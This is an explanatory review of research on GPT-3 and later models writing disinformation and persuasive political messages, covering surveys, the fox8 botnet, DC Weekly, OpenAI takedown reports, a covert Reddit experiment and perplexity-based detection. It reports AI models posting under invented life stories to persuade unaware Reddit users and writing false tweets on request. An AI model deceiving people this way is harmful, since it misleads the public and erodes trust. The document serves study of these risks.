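Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, chose 11 topics that attract false claims: climate change, vaccine safety, the theory of evolution, COVID-19, mask safety, vaccines and autism, homeopathy for cancer, the flat Earth, 5G and COVID-19, antibiotics and viral infections, and whether COVID-19 is the same as influenza. They collected real tweets through Twitter's search and asked GPT-3 for ten accurate and ten false tweets on each topic. Two of them independently checked the tweets against current science, counting a tweet as false if it contained even one false statement. The team kept only the tweets on which the two agreed.

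This left 220 tweets, 20 per topic. For each topic, Twitter users had written ten and GPT-3 had written ten, with five true and five false tweets from each source. The team turned each text into an image of a tweet with an invented name and username.

The team recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements in October and November 2022. Of 869 people, 697 completed the survey at a plausible speed. Most lived in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the United States or Ireland. Many were middle-aged or older, and most had a degree. Each saw one tweet per topic and judged whether it was accurate or misinformation, and whether a real person or an AI had written it. To keep people interested, the team promised them their scores at the end.

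Spitale and colleagues call the model only "GPT-3" and accessed it through OpenAI's API, which offered several versions by then. One of these, text-davinci-002, was commonly called GPT-3, although OpenAI later counted it in the GPT-3.5 series. The exact version is therefore uncertain, but the tweets did not come from ChatGPT, which had not been released when the survey began.

| Kind of tweet | Readers right about its accuracy | Readers who thought a person wrote it | Average time to judge its accuracy |
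|---|---|---|---|
| True, by a Twitter user | 72% | 67% | 29.1 seconds |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 66% | 21.0 seconds |
| False, by a Twitter user | 92% | 60% | 23.3 seconds |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 60% | 19.9 seconds |

### A three-point difference

The claim that GPT-3 "disinforms better" than people is based on the last two rows. Readers mistook 11% of GPT-3's false tweets for accurate ones, compared with 8% of false tweets by Twitter users. That is roughly a third more mistakes, or three more per 100 judgments.

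The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0032), but Spitale and colleagues warn that a sample this large can make small differences highly significant. They argue that the gap still matters because even a small advantage adds up over a very large number of posts. That is true if the gap also exists on a real platform, which they did not test.

The choice of tweets adds uncertainty too, because the study had many respondents but only 55 tweets of each kind, and some false tweets are more believable than others. Suppose the share of readers who believe a false tweet varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented figure). Two random sets of 55 tweets could then easily differ by three points even if GPT-3 and Twitter users were equally good at deceiving people. The test that produced the p-value compared respondents' scores, so it is little evidence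 that another 55 tweets would give the same result.

Readers correctly accepted 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets but only 72% of those by Twitter users, a difference four times as large as the one for false tweets. Across true and false tweets together, they judged 87% of GPT-3's tweets correctly and 82% of people's. Readers were therefore better at telling truth from falsehood when GPT-3 wrote the tweets, which is nearly the opposite of what the word "disinforms" suggests.

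People also took about six seconds less to judge GPT-3's tweets, although the four kinds of tweet were similar in length. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text is easier to read and understand. The way they collected the tweets may explain part of the advantage. They asked GPT-3 to make a case, such as why climate change is real, while Twitter users may have been joking, answering someone else or assuming that their followers knew the background. The researchers acknowledge that tweets by public health institutions would be a useful comparison, and a health agency's staff might well write more clearly than random users.

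Later summaries have tended to report the smaller result. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* repeats the scores for false tweets, 0.92 and 0.89, and concludes that the model was better at misinforming people, but it omits the larger advantage for accurate tweets.

### Telling GPT-3 from Twitter users

Readers could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those by Twitter users. They thought a person had written 63% of the tweets in each group. Spitale and colleagues report that readers were right about 63% of the human tweets and 37% of GPT-3's, which is about what someone would score by labeling 63% of all the tweets "human" at random. The higher score on human tweets, which they describe as readers being better at recognizing the origin of real tweets, comes entirely from readers' tendency to answer "real person". Readers of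 o1's Amazon reviews had a similar tendency.

Whether a tweet was true affected readers' guesses about its author slightly more than who actually wrote it did. Readers attributed about two thirds of the true tweets to people, but only 60% of the false ones. Perhaps some readers took an obvious falsehood as a sign that a machine had written the tweet.

The survey also asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how easy they thought each task was, once before they started and once after they finished but before they saw their scores. Their confidence in spotting disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49. Their confidence in spotting AI-written text fell from 2.69 or 2.79 (the article gives both figures) to 1.70.

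Spitale and colleagues offer "resignation theory" as an explanation for the fall in confidence. On this theory, people who face a lot of text of uncertain origin may give up on judging it, but the survey did not measure whether anyone gave up. The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, which is that people discovered they had no reliable clues. If so, their lower confidence was justified, because they had been guessing.

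### Requests that GPT-3 did not carry out

GPT-3 wrote accurate tweets in response to 99 of 101 requests for accurate information, but false tweets in response to only 80 of 102 requests for disinformation. Spitale and colleagues call these failures to follow requests "disobedience", in quotation marks because they do not think GPT-3 has intentions.

The failures were more common for some topics, including the supposed link between vaccines and autism. The researchers assume, but didn't test, that GPT-3's training data contained many texts debunking that link. By 2022 OpenAI had also trained some versions of GPT-3 with human feedback, which could have had a similar effect. We can't tell the two explanations apart without knowing exactly which version the researchers used.

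These failures also limit what the survey can show. Readers saw only the false GPT-3 tweets that had passed a check by two scientists. Someone who asked GPT-3 for false tweets and posted them without reading them would have published accurate information about a fifth of the time.

The team also had GPT-3 judge the accuracy of the tweets. It recognized 89% of the false ones, about the same as the human respondents (90%), but only 64% of the accurate ones, compared with 78% for people. The researchers therefore suggest that health campaigns have GPT-3 draft messages and trained people check them. However, the study compared GPT-3's drafting only with that of ordinary Twitter users, and nobody in the study had special training in checking facts. The results on checking also come from one old model and do not show how well newer ones check claims.

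### Why judging a tweet is not the same as being persuaded

Spitale and colleagues did not ask people for their views on vaccines, climate change or any other topic before and after reading, so their results show whether people believed the tweets' claims, not whether the tweets changed their minds. A respondent who has long believed that vaccines cause autism will call a tweet with that claim accurate, whoever wrote it, even though the tweet has not changed their view.

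The setting was also quite unlike a social-media feed. Respondents knew that some tweets were false and that they would be scored, and they spent 20 to 30 seconds on each one. In a feed, people may scroll past a post in a second or two without asking whether it is true. They can also see who posted it, the account's earlier posts and other people's responses, none of which the survey included. Inattention could make people easier to fool, or it could mean that most posts don't affect them. The survey can't show which is more likely.

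### Short messages about China and Afghanistan

Two years earlier, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had tested whether GPT-3's messages could change opinions. For CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), they tried GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. These included writing many short messages on one theme, rewriting news articles with a slant and inventing posts in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. The work predates GPT-3.5, and OpenAI gave the team free access to GPT-3, which was not yet open to the public.

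To test persuasion, the researchers had GPT-3 write short arguments for and against two policies: withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. They chose which messages to use. Survey respondents read five messages on one side of an issue and gave their own position, which the researchers compared with the answers of a control group.

Lohn and Musser, two members of the team, presented some of the messages in *Disinformation at Scale* (2021), a talk at a security conference. One message called sanctions "senseless self-harm" and argued that they would make China less cooperative on climate change. Another defended a continued American presence in Afghanistan by pointing to the country's stability. People post political opinions like these every day, so the experiment tested whether GPT-3 can argue a case. It provides little evidence about whether people believe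 false claims written by the model.

The largest reported shift was in opinion on sanctions against China. Among people who had read five messages against sanctions, 40% opposed them, compared with 22% in the control group. CSET called this a doubling, which is a slight exaggeration, but 18 percentage points is still a big difference for such a short text. Messages in favor of sanctions had a much weaker effect, and the researchers could not explain why. Because the results were so uneven, the largest shift isn't good evidence of the typical effect of GPT-3's messages.

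Dunhill (2021) reports in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* that respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when the messages matched their own views. These ratings may partly reflect agreement, since a person who already opposes sanctions is likely to find an argument against them convincing.

Dunhill also reports that in one case the messages made people 54% more likely to agree with a position. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 31% or from 50% to 77%. Dunhill gives the sample size as 1,171 Americans, while Infosecurity Magazine (2021), reporting on the talk, gives it as around 1,700 participants.

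### What the Georgetown survey leaves open

The survey did not compare GPT-3's messages with messages written by people. A student or a newspaper columnist might have moved respondents just as much with five arguments against sanctions. Many respondents probably had no firm view on sanctions, and they read five arguments on one side and none on the other. The effect would probably be smaller for opinions about abortion or gun control, where most Americans have already heard both sides.

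CSET considered its results across the six tasks a low-end estimate, because a government with more money and fewer scruples could get more out of such a system. That is reasonable for the quality and number of messages, but other features of the survey probably increased the effect. The researchers picked the messages, and respondents had to read them and gave their opinions soon afterwards. In a real campaign, many people would never see the posts, and those who did might forget them within a week.

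According to Infosecurity Magazine, Musser argued that a mass of mediocre arguments for a position might have an effect like the one in the survey. This is plausible but untested, because respondents read five selected messages, not hundreds of mediocre ones.

Lohn and Musser also estimated what it would cost to produce such a mass. Their calculation assumes about 850 million tweets a day on Twitter, a campaign that supplies 1% of them and a length of about 30 tokens per tweet. GPT-3 needed 1.5 seconds for a tweet, on hardware that cost about $50 an hour:

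- 1% of 850 million is 8.5 million tweets a day.
- At 1.5 seconds each, that is about 12.8 million seconds of computing a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the campaign needs roughly 150 copies of GPT-3 running at once.
- 150 copies at $50 an hour cost about $65 million a year.

That is about two cents per tweet, but the price soon fell. When Gambetti and Han generated their Yelp reviews, OpenAI charged two cents per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, a 30-token tweet cost 0.06 cents, and the same campaign would have cost under $2 million a year.

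The accounts would have been harder to get. If each one posted once an hour, the campaign would have needed about 350,000 of them. CSET therefore recommended that platforms focus on finding fake accounts and networks rather than on working out who wrote each text.

Spitale's results also cast doubt on one of the Georgetown team's broader conclusions, quoted by Dunhill, that systems like GPT-3 "seem better suited for disinformation" than for information. In the tweet experiment, GPT-3 had a larger advantage over people when it wrote accurate tweets than when it wrote false ones, and it followed requests for accurate tweets more reliably. GPT-3 did different tasks in the two projects, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but their differences are a good reason not to generalize from either project.

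### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 against human writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, includes the comparison with human writers that the Georgetown survey lacked. It reports three preregistered experiments, run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans in total. Participants gave their views on a policy before and after reading a message.

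The messages were much longer than tweets. In the first experiment, about banning smoking in public places, the model's messages averaged 189 words and those written by people averaged 158. In the second, about banning assault weapons, the averages were 285 and 242. The team used text-davinci-002, which they called GPT-3, for the first experiment and text-davinci-003, which they called GPT-3.5, for the other two.

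Participants in the first two experiments read one of four kinds of text:

- a message by the model
- a message by a person who supported the policy, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive writer
- a message by the model that another participant had picked as the best of five
- a text on something unrelated, such as the history of skiing

The researchers measured support on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher support was in each group than among people who read the unrelated text, after adjusting for participants' earlier views. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

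| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| By the model | 3.6 points (1.9 to 5.3) | 1.8 points (0.7 to 2.9) |
| By a person | 3.4 points (1.7 to 5.1) | 2.4 points (1.2 to 3.5) |
| By the model, picked by a person | 5.0 points (3.3 to 6.8) | 2.4 points (1.2 to 3.5) |

In the third experiment, text-davinci-003 wrote messages, each in favor of one of four policies: a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration. The messages raised support by 3.2 points on average. The experiment had no human-written message for comparison.

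These effects are small. A participant with a score of 50 would typically have moved to about 52 or 54. But Bai and colleagues point out that political messages written by people usually have small effects too, and that campaigns often have no detectable effect.

The model's messages were about as persuasive as those written by people. The model's messages did better by 0.3 points on the smoking ban, and people's did better by 0.5 points on the assault weapons ban, but neither difference was significant. The margins of error are fairly wide compared with the effects. On assault weapons, people's messages could have been up to 1.7 points more persuasive, nearly as much as the whole effect of the model's messages. The human writers were ordinary supporters, not campaign professionals, and wrote somewhat shorter texts.

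It is less clear whether having a person choose the messages helps. Over the two experiments, messages that a person had picked from five did 0.9 points better than unselected ones, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). Bai and colleagues cite other research that found ordinary people are poor at predicting which political messages will persuade.

### Who changed their minds

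In the first two experiments, the model's messages moved strong Democrats about five points more than strong Republicans. This difference is larger than the average effect in either experiment, so the strongest Republicans may hardly have moved. Messages written by people showed a similar pattern. The model's messages also worked better on participants who already leaned towards the policy.

These results don't suggest that the messages won over people who opposed the policies. Because the analyses were exploratory and Democrats favor most of the policies tested, it isn't clear whether a model arguing for a conservative policy would persuade Republicans more easily. The first two experiments also excluded people whose support was already above 95 points and had little room to rise. The average shift in the whole population would probably be a little smaller.

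In the second experiment, the team asked participants who had probably written the message and offered seven answers, one of which was an AI program. Only 5.6% of those who read the model's text chose the AI program, compared with 5.3% of those who read a person's. In Spitale's survey, which offered only a real person and an AI as answers, readers suspected an AI 37% of the time, whoever had written the tweet. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, people who weren't thinking about AI rarely suspected it. This matters because real posts don't come with a question about who wrote them. The rate of suspicion would probably be higher now that so many people use chatbots.

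Although few participants suspected a machine, they rated the model's messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human ones. They thought the human writers told more vivid stories. Bai and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of message may persuade in different ways, but they warn that their method can't establish what caused the change.

### Comparing the size of the shifts

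The 18-point shift on China sanctions isn't directly comparable to Bai's two to four points, because the first is a change in the share of people who take a position and the second is the average movement along a scale.

Suppose 100 people each have a score of 51, and any score above 50 counts as support. A message that lowers every score by two points moves the average only from 51 to 49, but the share of supporters falls from 100% to zero. The example is extreme, but it shows how small changes in opinion can greatly change the percentage of supporters when many people are near the middle. Without the Georgetown results on a comparable scale, there is no good way to tell how much of the gap this explains.

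Longer texts can also greatly increase the share of people who agree with a claim. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that 24.4% of Americans agreed with the main claim of a propaganda article without reading any version of it, compared with 43.5% of those who read a version by GPT-3 (davinci) and 47.4% of those who read real propaganda from Iran or Russia. Several of the claims were false or debatable, whereas Bai and colleagues avoided misinformation for ethical reasons.

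None of the three projects shows how long the changes lasted. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped for and adjusted their answers. Bai and colleagues cite research that found this rarely happens in online surveys like theirs, so it probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

### Messages by newer models

Newer models write better than GPT-3, but their short messages are not necessarily much more persuasive. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) compared political messages by language models of different sizes and found evidence of a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount of persuasion. The same gain therefore takes a larger and larger increase in size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from staying on topic and writing coherently. Once a model can do both, extra size should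 add little to the persuasiveness of a single message.

Bai and colleagues expected their results to hold for GPT-4 because its messages used similar language to the earlier ones, but they did not show GPT-4's messages to participants.

That expectation has some support from Argyle and colleagues (2025), who found that messages by GPT-4 changed attitudes. Neither messages tailored to the individual reader nor exchanges in which the reader responded to the model were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This weakens the common fear that a model will be far more persuasive if it knows who it is writing to. Earlier evidence was mixed. Bai and colleagues describe one study in which readers rated tailored messages as more persuasive and another in which tailoring did not increase support for a policy.

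The scaling result may be out of date, and factors other than size also affect how persuasive a model is. More recent experiments on political persuasion found clear differences between companies' models, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The researchers attribute much of the recent increase in persuasiveness to general improvements in the models.

*Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence* (2025) reports a study in which 138 people compared original vaccine messages with versions that ChatGPT had revised. They preferred ChatGPT's version in four of six cases. Chance alone would produce four or more out of six about a third of the time, and the overall preference was not significant (p = 0.46). The researchers nevertheless considered some of the revised messages highly effective. But people can like a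 message without changing their minds, and the study's comparison did not measure whether anyone became more willing to get vaccinated.

Labeling text as AI-generated may reduce its persuasiveness less for arguments than for reviews. Bai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gallegos and others titled *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In the experiments by Knight and colleagues, however, a ChatGPT label made readers rate restaurant reviews as less persuasive. This may be because a review depends on the writer having eaten the meal, while the quality of an argument for a carbon tax doesn't depend on who makes it.

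Tests outside surveys are rarer. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes an experiment in which researchers sent legislators a random mix of human-written and AI-written emails. The response rates differed by less than 2%. The headline names ChatGPT but not the underlying model. The legislators or their staff evidently treated the AI's emails much like letters from constituents, but a reply doesn't show that anyone changed a vote. Researchers who posted model-written comments on Reddit came closer to measuring persuasion in a real discussion.

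## Model-written accounts and comments on real platforms

On a real platform, unlike in a survey, a post needs an account that stays open and an audience that sees it. In the best-documented cases, operators seem to have found it harder to get accounts and audiences than convincing text. These cases include a spam network on Twitter that probably used GPT-3.5, a Russian-linked news site, campaigns that OpenAI found on its own service, and a secret experiment on Reddit with newer models.

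### The fox8 network on Twitter

When ChatGPT refused a request in early 2023, its answer often included the words "as an AI language model". Some Twitter accounts posted these refusals by mistake. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts were probably not bots (accounts run at least partly by software). In a sample of 100, 76 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

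Several of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three, found strong signs that they formed a single network, and named it "fox8" after one of the sites. The sites posed as news outlets but took their articles from publishers such as Forbes and Vox, and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to these sites. Most of the network's popular hashtags were about cryptocurrency, so the motive was probably money rather than politics.

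Yang and Menczer don't say which version of ChatGPT the network used. The sites date from February 2023 and the search ended in April, so the network most likely used GPT-3.5, although some users had access to GPT-4 from March.

The bots behaved quite like people. On average, 26% of their tweets were original, 36% were replies, and the rest were retweets or quotes. Many also posted selfies stolen from other sites. They followed and answered one another to look popular. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had tweeted the ChatGPT phrase. The average bot had 74 followers, about 14 of whom were other fox8 bots. Yang and Menczer did not measure how many people saw the tweets, but with about 60 followers outside the botnet, the average bot had little reach of its own.

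Roughly 1% of the network's recent tweets (1,205) contained text revealing that ChatGPT had written them. In 81% of these, ChatGPT refused to write something harmful or hateful. In another 12%, it said it couldn't do a task, such as browsing Twitter. These percentages don't show what ChatGPT was usually asked to do, because harmless requests rarely produce a refusal.

This way of finding bots catches only careless operators. A simple filter would have removed every tweet that contained the phrase, and a model without safeguards would not have refused the prompts. Botometer, a program that scores Twitter accounts using more than 1,000 features, classified almost all the fox8 accounts as human. Yang and Menczer call the network "likely the tip of the iceberg". That is a reasonable guess, but their search can't show how many better-run networks it missed.

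### DC Weekly before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the propaganda site DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI. The site looked like an American news outlet, but its journalists were fictional and it belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied its stories nearly word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, an American partisan site, and RT, a Russian state outlet. After that, it used AI to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media.

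An article from the first day of the change carried a notice that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated it. The model may have written this notice itself, and language models are often wrong about their own version, so the site may have used GPT-3.5. Leftover notes in other articles showed that the operators had instructed the model to take a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The operators had also used AI to score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

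After the change, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busy period earlier in 2023. Wack and colleagues chose that period because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as spending more money.

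They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. Their main measure is entropy, which is low if a text is about one topic and high if it mixes many:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic *i*. Average entropy rose 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers describe as almost double. But they calculated entropy for each article and then averaged it, so the result shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. The wider range of sources and the sharp rise in articles about guns and crime are better evidence that the site's coverage broadened. The rise in gun and crime articles remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

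To measure persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site started using AI and ten published after. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI therefore seems to have let the operators publish much more without making the articles much less persuasive. With only ten articles from each period, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

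DC Weekly's biggest success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The survey doesn't explain this success. Wack and colleagues describe the site's false stories as carefully crafted, and think the many rewritten news articles mainly served to make the site look genuine. The yacht story reached a wide audience because people who already had followers shared it.

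### Campaigns that OpenAI found

In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on users it had banned for scams, hacking and covert propaganda. Among them, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ten cases, including spam comments that apparently came from the Philippines. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on engagement. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* followed in June 2026.

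| Campaign | What the operators posted | Response that OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Defense of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles on fake news pages, and comments that supported Rudnev or criticized Argentina's legal system and Rolling Stone Argentina | Typically under ten reactions per Facebook post, but some regional news sites published the articles |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Facebook posts, and articles by an invented expert | At most about 3,000 followers per page, but several news sites published the articles |
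| Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | Posts in several languages, and comments for other accounts | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch |
| Attacks on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Memes, videos and comments, apparently not made with ChatGPT | Usually no engagement on X, and at most 108 views for a meme on the art site Pixiv |
| Two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy | Comments and cartoons on X | Little or none for most posts |

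The Rybar tweets come closest to a controlled comparison. A user had ChatGPT write seven tweets in a single request, and six X accounts posted six of them. The account with the most-viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers, and the one with the least-viewed tweet had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. The tweets' wording also varied, so this was not an experiment, but wording alone is unlikely to explain why one tweet got 2,600 times as many views as another. View counts don't show whether anyone believed the tweets.

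The campaigns in Argentina and Africa did better when their content appeared on news sites that already had an audience. In Africa, many of the articles appeared under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. OpenAI doesn't report how many people read the articles.

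Fake accounts were also hard to keep. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, but the operators apparently ran it anyway. According to their own status report, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. The user behind that report described a much larger organization, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain the poor results.

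X also suspended a set of accounts connected with the June cases, most of which had only a few posts and few or no followers. One of the groups had used ChatGPT to polish a report on Facebook. The report stressed believable everyday personas, backup accounts and ways to avoid detection. The group evidently saw the accounts as a serious problem, even with a model to write their posts.

None of the cases in the two 2026 reports involved product reviews. The closest case was a romance scam from Cambodia, whose fake dating platform showed AI-written announcements congratulating invented clients on their prizes. The scammers' messages suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Targeted advertisements seem to have brought in many of the victims.

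OpenAI reports only what it catches on its own service, and operators can use other companies' models or run an open one on their own computers. It only learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because someone asked ChatGPT to edit the status report. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that posts written with its product did little harm. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced another ban, on accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community in Israel.

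### A secret experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there to see how many deltas they would earn. They described the results in a short, anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

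The software chose posts that a model could answer without knowledge of recent events, then randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the "generic" method, the models received only the post. In the "personalized" method, they also received another model's guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. Both methods used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all much newer than GPT-3.5. The "community" method used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas.

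For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner, and the software usually posted it after about 15 minutes.

| Who or what replied | Share of replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
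| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Giving the models information about the poster made almost no difference to how persuasive their replies were, much as Argyle and colleagues found for political messages. Fine-tuning on successful replies seems to have made the models less persuasive, although the fine-tuned models' replies still did better than the average human reply.

The 3% for humans covers all direct replies to a post, including hasty ones, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. But a weak comparison group can't explain the whole gap, because the AI's generic replies also had a higher success rate than about 96% of the individual users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

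A bigger problem is that the analysis left out every post that its writer later deleted, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts earned 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. The comment total may include follow-up comments and replies to deleted posts, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the published ones. Still, the 8% rate suggests the advantage over people may have been smaller than the summary implies.

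A delta also shows only that someone said their view had changed, on a forum where people ask to be challenged. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later. Some forum members questioned whether the researchers could be sure the posters were human.

### Invented lives

Some of the Reddit accounts used made-up identities as well as arguments. One claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counselor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a Llama model to label 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. About 43% claimed an identity for the writer, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. Three quarters cited outside sources such as studies or laws. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human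 replies did not appeal to authority in this way.

Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which tactics earned deltas, and the released comments don't show which method produced them. The false life stories may therefore explain some of the AI's success. The result is still relevant to covert campaigns, since a propagandist could tell the same lies, but it doesn't show that an honest chatbot would be as persuasive.

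In *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), researchers ran a YouTube account that openly described itself as an AI fact-checker. YouTube's moderation system removed many of its first comments, possibly because they contained links or because the account said it was a bot. Some later comments got no replies, while others started lively debates. One user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis.

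The Zurich researchers reported that no forum user ever suggested that AI had written their comments. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, although the order of events is not entirely clear. When the researchers told the moderators about the experiment, their list already included accounts that Reddit had removed for breaking its rules.

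### Why the Reddit results were not published

The people who received the AI's replies had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content. The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the study was important enough to justify it and would not have worked if people had known. The moderators disagreed, and their announcement of April 2025, preserved in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), also accuses the researchers of switching from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without asking the university's ethics commission. The instructions for guessing users' personal details falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

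Outside researchers also criticized the experiment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people, which could damage the forum even if the comments did no harm.

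The ethics commission had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. It later gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also permanently stopped using the data.

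The results remain unpublished because of how the researchers obtained them, not because anyone showed they were wrong. But without the full data, outsiders can't check how much the deleted posts affected the rates.

### A small threat, or campaigns that nobody found?

The low engagement may mean that model-written propaganda isn't much of a threat. Models make good text easy to produce, but operators still need followers and accounts that the platform doesn't close. Even the large Chinese organization got almost no response to its campaign against Takaichi, as far as OpenAI could see. Yang and Menczer also looked for bots with more careful operators by scoring 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts with a text detector in May 2023. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. This is some evidence that such bots were rare at the time, though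 the detector was unreliable on short tweets.

The other reading is that researchers mostly find the campaigns that make mistakes. The fox8 operator posted refusal messages, DC Weekly published its own instructions, and a Chinese operator described secret campaigns to ChatGPT. A more careful group could avoid these mistakes. The Reddit experiment ran for four months without users noticing, and the moderators learned of it from the researchers. Finding such campaigns may also have become harder in the United States. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had all cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

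Both readings may be partly right. The known cases are good reason to doubt that fluent text alone can reach a large audience, but they don't reveal how many successful campaigns remain hidden. Engagement is also a poor measure of whether some campaigns met their goals. Insults aimed at a dissident can do harm even if nobody else reads them, and OpenAI thought the campaign in Argentina was meant to create the appearance of public support rather than win it.

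Fake reviews don't need followers to reach an audience. A tweet from an account with 74 followers may go unseen, but a shopping site displays a new customer's review next to the product, where people about to buy it can read it. The low engagement with political campaigns is therefore weak evidence that fake reviews will fail too. The seller does still need accounts that the site accepts as real customers, though.

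## How well software detects model-written reviews and posts

A platform can check the text of a review as well as the account that posted it. In 2024, a commercial detector classified all of GPT-4's reviews in Kovács's test as human-written. A year later, the best detectors recognized nearly all the reviews that newer models wrote in response to simple requests. Very short posts and text in a particular person's style are harder to recognize. Even a good detector can wrongly flag many human-written reviews if few of the reviews it checks are model-written.

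### How predictable is the text?

Some detectors rely on perplexity, the measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, which Gambetti and Han used in their Yelp scan. Without logarithms, the formula for a text of *t* words is:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ))^(1/t)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Two short sentences with invented probabilities show how it works:

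- "The food was great" (1/10, 1/5, 1/2, 1/4): (10 × 5 × 2 × 4)^(1/4) ≈ 4.5
- "The food was wobbly" (1/10, 1/5, 1/2, 1/10,000): (10 × 5 × 2 × 10,000)^(1/4) ≈ 31.6

A low score suggests machine text, but a single odd word makes the second score seven times as high as the first. One word affects the score of a long text much less, which is partly why short reviews are hard to judge.

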